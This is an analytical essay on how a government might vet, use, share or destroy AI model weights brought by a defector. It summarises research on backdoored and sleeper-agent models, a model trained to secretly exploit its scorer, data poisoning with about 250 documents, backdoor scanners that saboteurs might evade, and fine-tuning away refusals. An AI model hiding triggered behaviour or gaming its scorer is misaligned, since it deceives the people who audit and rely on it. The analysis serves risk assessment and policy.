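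Model weights from a defector would be easy to fake. A fabricator could download a published Chinese model, train it briefly on military documents and offer it as a state secret. The receiving government could check for this by comparing the weights with those of published models, since brief training changes most weights only slightly. But a match would not prove fraud, because a real military developer might also start from a published model. The government would still have to vet the defector as it would any human source.

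### What tests can and cannot find

Running a model shows at least some of what it can do, but not who else has a copy. It may also fail to reveal a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date. A hostile state could send a false defector with a doctored model, hoping the recipient would use it to write software or sort intelligence reports.

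Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. Suppose one question in a million sets off the planted behaviour. Ten thousand randomly chosen questions would have about a 1% chance of including one of these, and a million would have about a 63% chance. A saboteur could make the trigger much rarer by choosing a long, meaningless phrase that no tester would think to type.

Retraining the model may not remove a hidden behaviour either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training a model against examples that provoked the bad behaviour made it better at recognising its real trigger, which hid the behaviour the rest of the time.

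Researchers have since made progress on detection. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a secret aim, to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data discovered the aim. The fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed. A government with a defector's file would be somewhere in between, because it would have the weights but probably not the training data. A defector who could describe that data or bring samples would help a lot.

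*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that looks for backdoors without access to the training data. It relies on the fact that a model tends to memorise the examples that taught it a backdoor. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of those examples, then searches them for a likely trigger. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The researchers tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion or so in the largest published Chinese models. A saboteur who knew about the scanner might also be able to design a backdoor to evade it.

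Even an honest defector could bring a doctored model. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 planted documents could give a model a backdoor, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. Their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and one more useful to an attacker might be harder to plant. But an outsider could put that many documents on the web, where developers collect training text, without the developer or the defector knowing.

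How much a possible backdoor matters depends on what the receiving government wants to do with the model. If it wants to learn what a rival's model can do, it can run the model on machines with no outside connection and accept some uncertainty about backdoors. It should load the file on isolated machines anyway, because some file formats for weights can also carry ordinary malware. If it wants the model to write code for its own networks, it would be taking a much larger risk, and it would usually have a safer model available.

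### A file that can outlast its carrier

When Pasechnik did not return from France, his superiors knew they had lost someone who understood much of the program. An employee who copied model weights would leave the original in place, so the developer might not find out for months, if at all. Neither the developer nor the receiving government could be sure how many copies existed.

The defector is also less necessary after the handover. American officials questioned Alibekov for a year because they needed the knowledge in his head, which gave them a reason to look after him. A model will run without its carrier, so a defector might keep a second copy, or encrypt the file and withhold the key until the new passports arrived. A government that wanted the only copy would therefore do well to make a generous offer early and honor it. After his hosts in Amman lost interest in him, Kamel went back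 to Iraq and was killed.

The receiving government could also make the weights more dangerous. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of what it knows, so further training can weaken the refusals and leave the knowledge in place. The government might remove the refusals to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon. It would then need to guard the unrestricted version even more closely than the original.

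Removing refusals would matter less if the model had never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering texts about biological threats out of the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. However, the models were fairly small and could still use dangerous information that a user supplied.

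### Keep, share, disclose or destroy

A government could study the weights and then delete them, or keep them and tell its allies what it had learned. Each extra copy increases the chance of a leak, so the best reason to keep the weights is to answer questions that can't be answered without them. Some of these questions will come up later, for example when analysts find unfamiliar software and want to know whether the model could have written it.

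Sharing weights with an ally would be harder than sharing a defector's knowledge was in 1989. Britain told the United States about Pasechnik almost at once and lost nothing by it, because a debriefing report contains only what its writers put in. Weights would give an ally the whole capability, but without them it would have to take the host government's conclusions on trust, as American agencies did when German intelligence kept them away from Curveball. A reasonable compromise would be to invite the ally's specialists to test the model on the host's machines, so that they could check the results without taking a copy.

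The receiving government could disclose the matter by publishing its findings or by informing the government from which the file was taken. A public accusation would be weaker than one about biological weapons, because no treaty like the Biological Weapons Convention bans military AI models. Publishing the weights themselves would end any control over who used them, and would be hard to justify if the model is dangerous.

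Telling the government that lost the weights could help both countries. Its officials could look for other thefts, fix the security flaw the defector had used and perhaps find out whether a criminal had also taken a copy. But they would also learn that a rival had the model, and might work out who took it. The defector's relatives still in the country could suffer as a result. Britain and the United States chose to protest privately in 1990 partly because they wanted the Soviet Union to end its biological weapons program. A government that holds a rival's model may have no similar demand to make.

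At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither quoted statement defines an incident. The channel would be useful if stolen weights had reached a criminal group, since both governments would want to find them. If the weights had reached only the other government, that government would find it awkward to report them, because it would have to admit having them.

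If the weights belonged to a company in a friendly country, the receiving government would have a simpler choice. It could tell the company and help it investigate. Returning the file would achieve little by itself, because the company would still have the original and could not confirm that the government had kept no copy.

The government would also struggle to prove that it had destroyed the weights. Iraq destroyed weapons in secret and could not convince inspectors that they were gone, and a deleted file leaves even less evidence than a destroyed missile. A government might even miss some of its own copies. In May 2008 Switzerland's president announced that the government had destroyed files from an investigation into suspected members of A.Q. Khan's network, including plans for nuclear weapons, to keep them from terrorists. Within a year officials had found copies in the federal prosecutor's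 archive.

For most governments, the most defensible course would be to keep one copy of the weights on an isolated machine, give allies supervised access, and set a date for deleting the copy. Telling the state of origin about the weights makes sense mainly when there is evidence that a third party also has them.

### Whether the weights could reach mass-casualty misusers

The worst outcome would be for the weights to reach people who wanted to kill on a large scale, for instance with a biological weapon. A defector is unlikely to give the weights to such people directly. Pasechnik, Alibekov and Kamel all sought a government's protection, and a terrorist group could not have offered them asylum or a new career. No public evidence shows that any of the three brought working material. The receiving government would also want to keep the weights to itself, because it would lose its advantage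 if others had them.

Three cases are weak evidence, though. Even if 60% of weapons defectors carried working material, three in a row would carry none about 6% of the time. Pasechnik and Alibekov also had little opportunity to take any, and a drive full of weights would be much easier to carry than a live culture. The sample is also biased, because people who secretly sold what they had would be far less likely to become famous as defectors.

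Khan is the most worrying precedent, because Pakistan's interest in exclusive possession did not stop his network from supplying three other countries.

Governments have also lost digital weapons. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, one of the organisations most experienced at keeping secrets. A month later the WannaCry attack used one of those tools to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

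Model weights have already leaked from people who received them legitimately. In February 2023 Meta began giving its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked one of its models. Neither model was especially dangerous, and Meta had approved many recipients, so these cases don't show how often a well-guarded file would leak.

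The risk of a leak therefore depends heavily on how many organisations hold a copy. Suppose each holder's copy has a 2% chance of leaking in any year, independently of the others. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with one holder and about 40% with five. The 2% is an invented figure, but for any small risk, a leak is nearly five times as likely with five holders as with one.

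Some insiders would not go to a government. They could sell the weights to a criminal group, or post them online in the belief that nobody should have a monopoly on powerful AI. The historical defectors went to embassies and palaces because they needed protection, but someone who hopes to stay anonymous needs it much less. If a company usually publishes its models, an employee who posts one that management had held back might not feel that this is a betrayal.

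A model can't do laboratory work by itself, so a group that obtained the leaked file would still have to make the weapon. The leak would make little difference if the group could already get a published model that was nearly as capable, but it could make a large difference if the stolen model was well ahead in biology and the public could otherwise use it only through the developer's filters.

A transfer to a single careful government seems unlikely to lead to mass-casualty misuse, and much of the danger comes from later copies and from insiders who avoid governments. The most useful evidence for revising this estimate would come from laboratory trials comparing novices who had the unrestricted model with novices who had only published models. A small difference would make even a careless recipient less alarming. It would also help to know whether the developer had filtered dangerous biology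 out of the training data, and how many organisations held copies.

The receiving government would also have to protect the file from skilled hackers, and not every government could. There is no public example so far of an employee selling or publishing a frontier model's weights, and a confirmed case would raise the estimate considerably.
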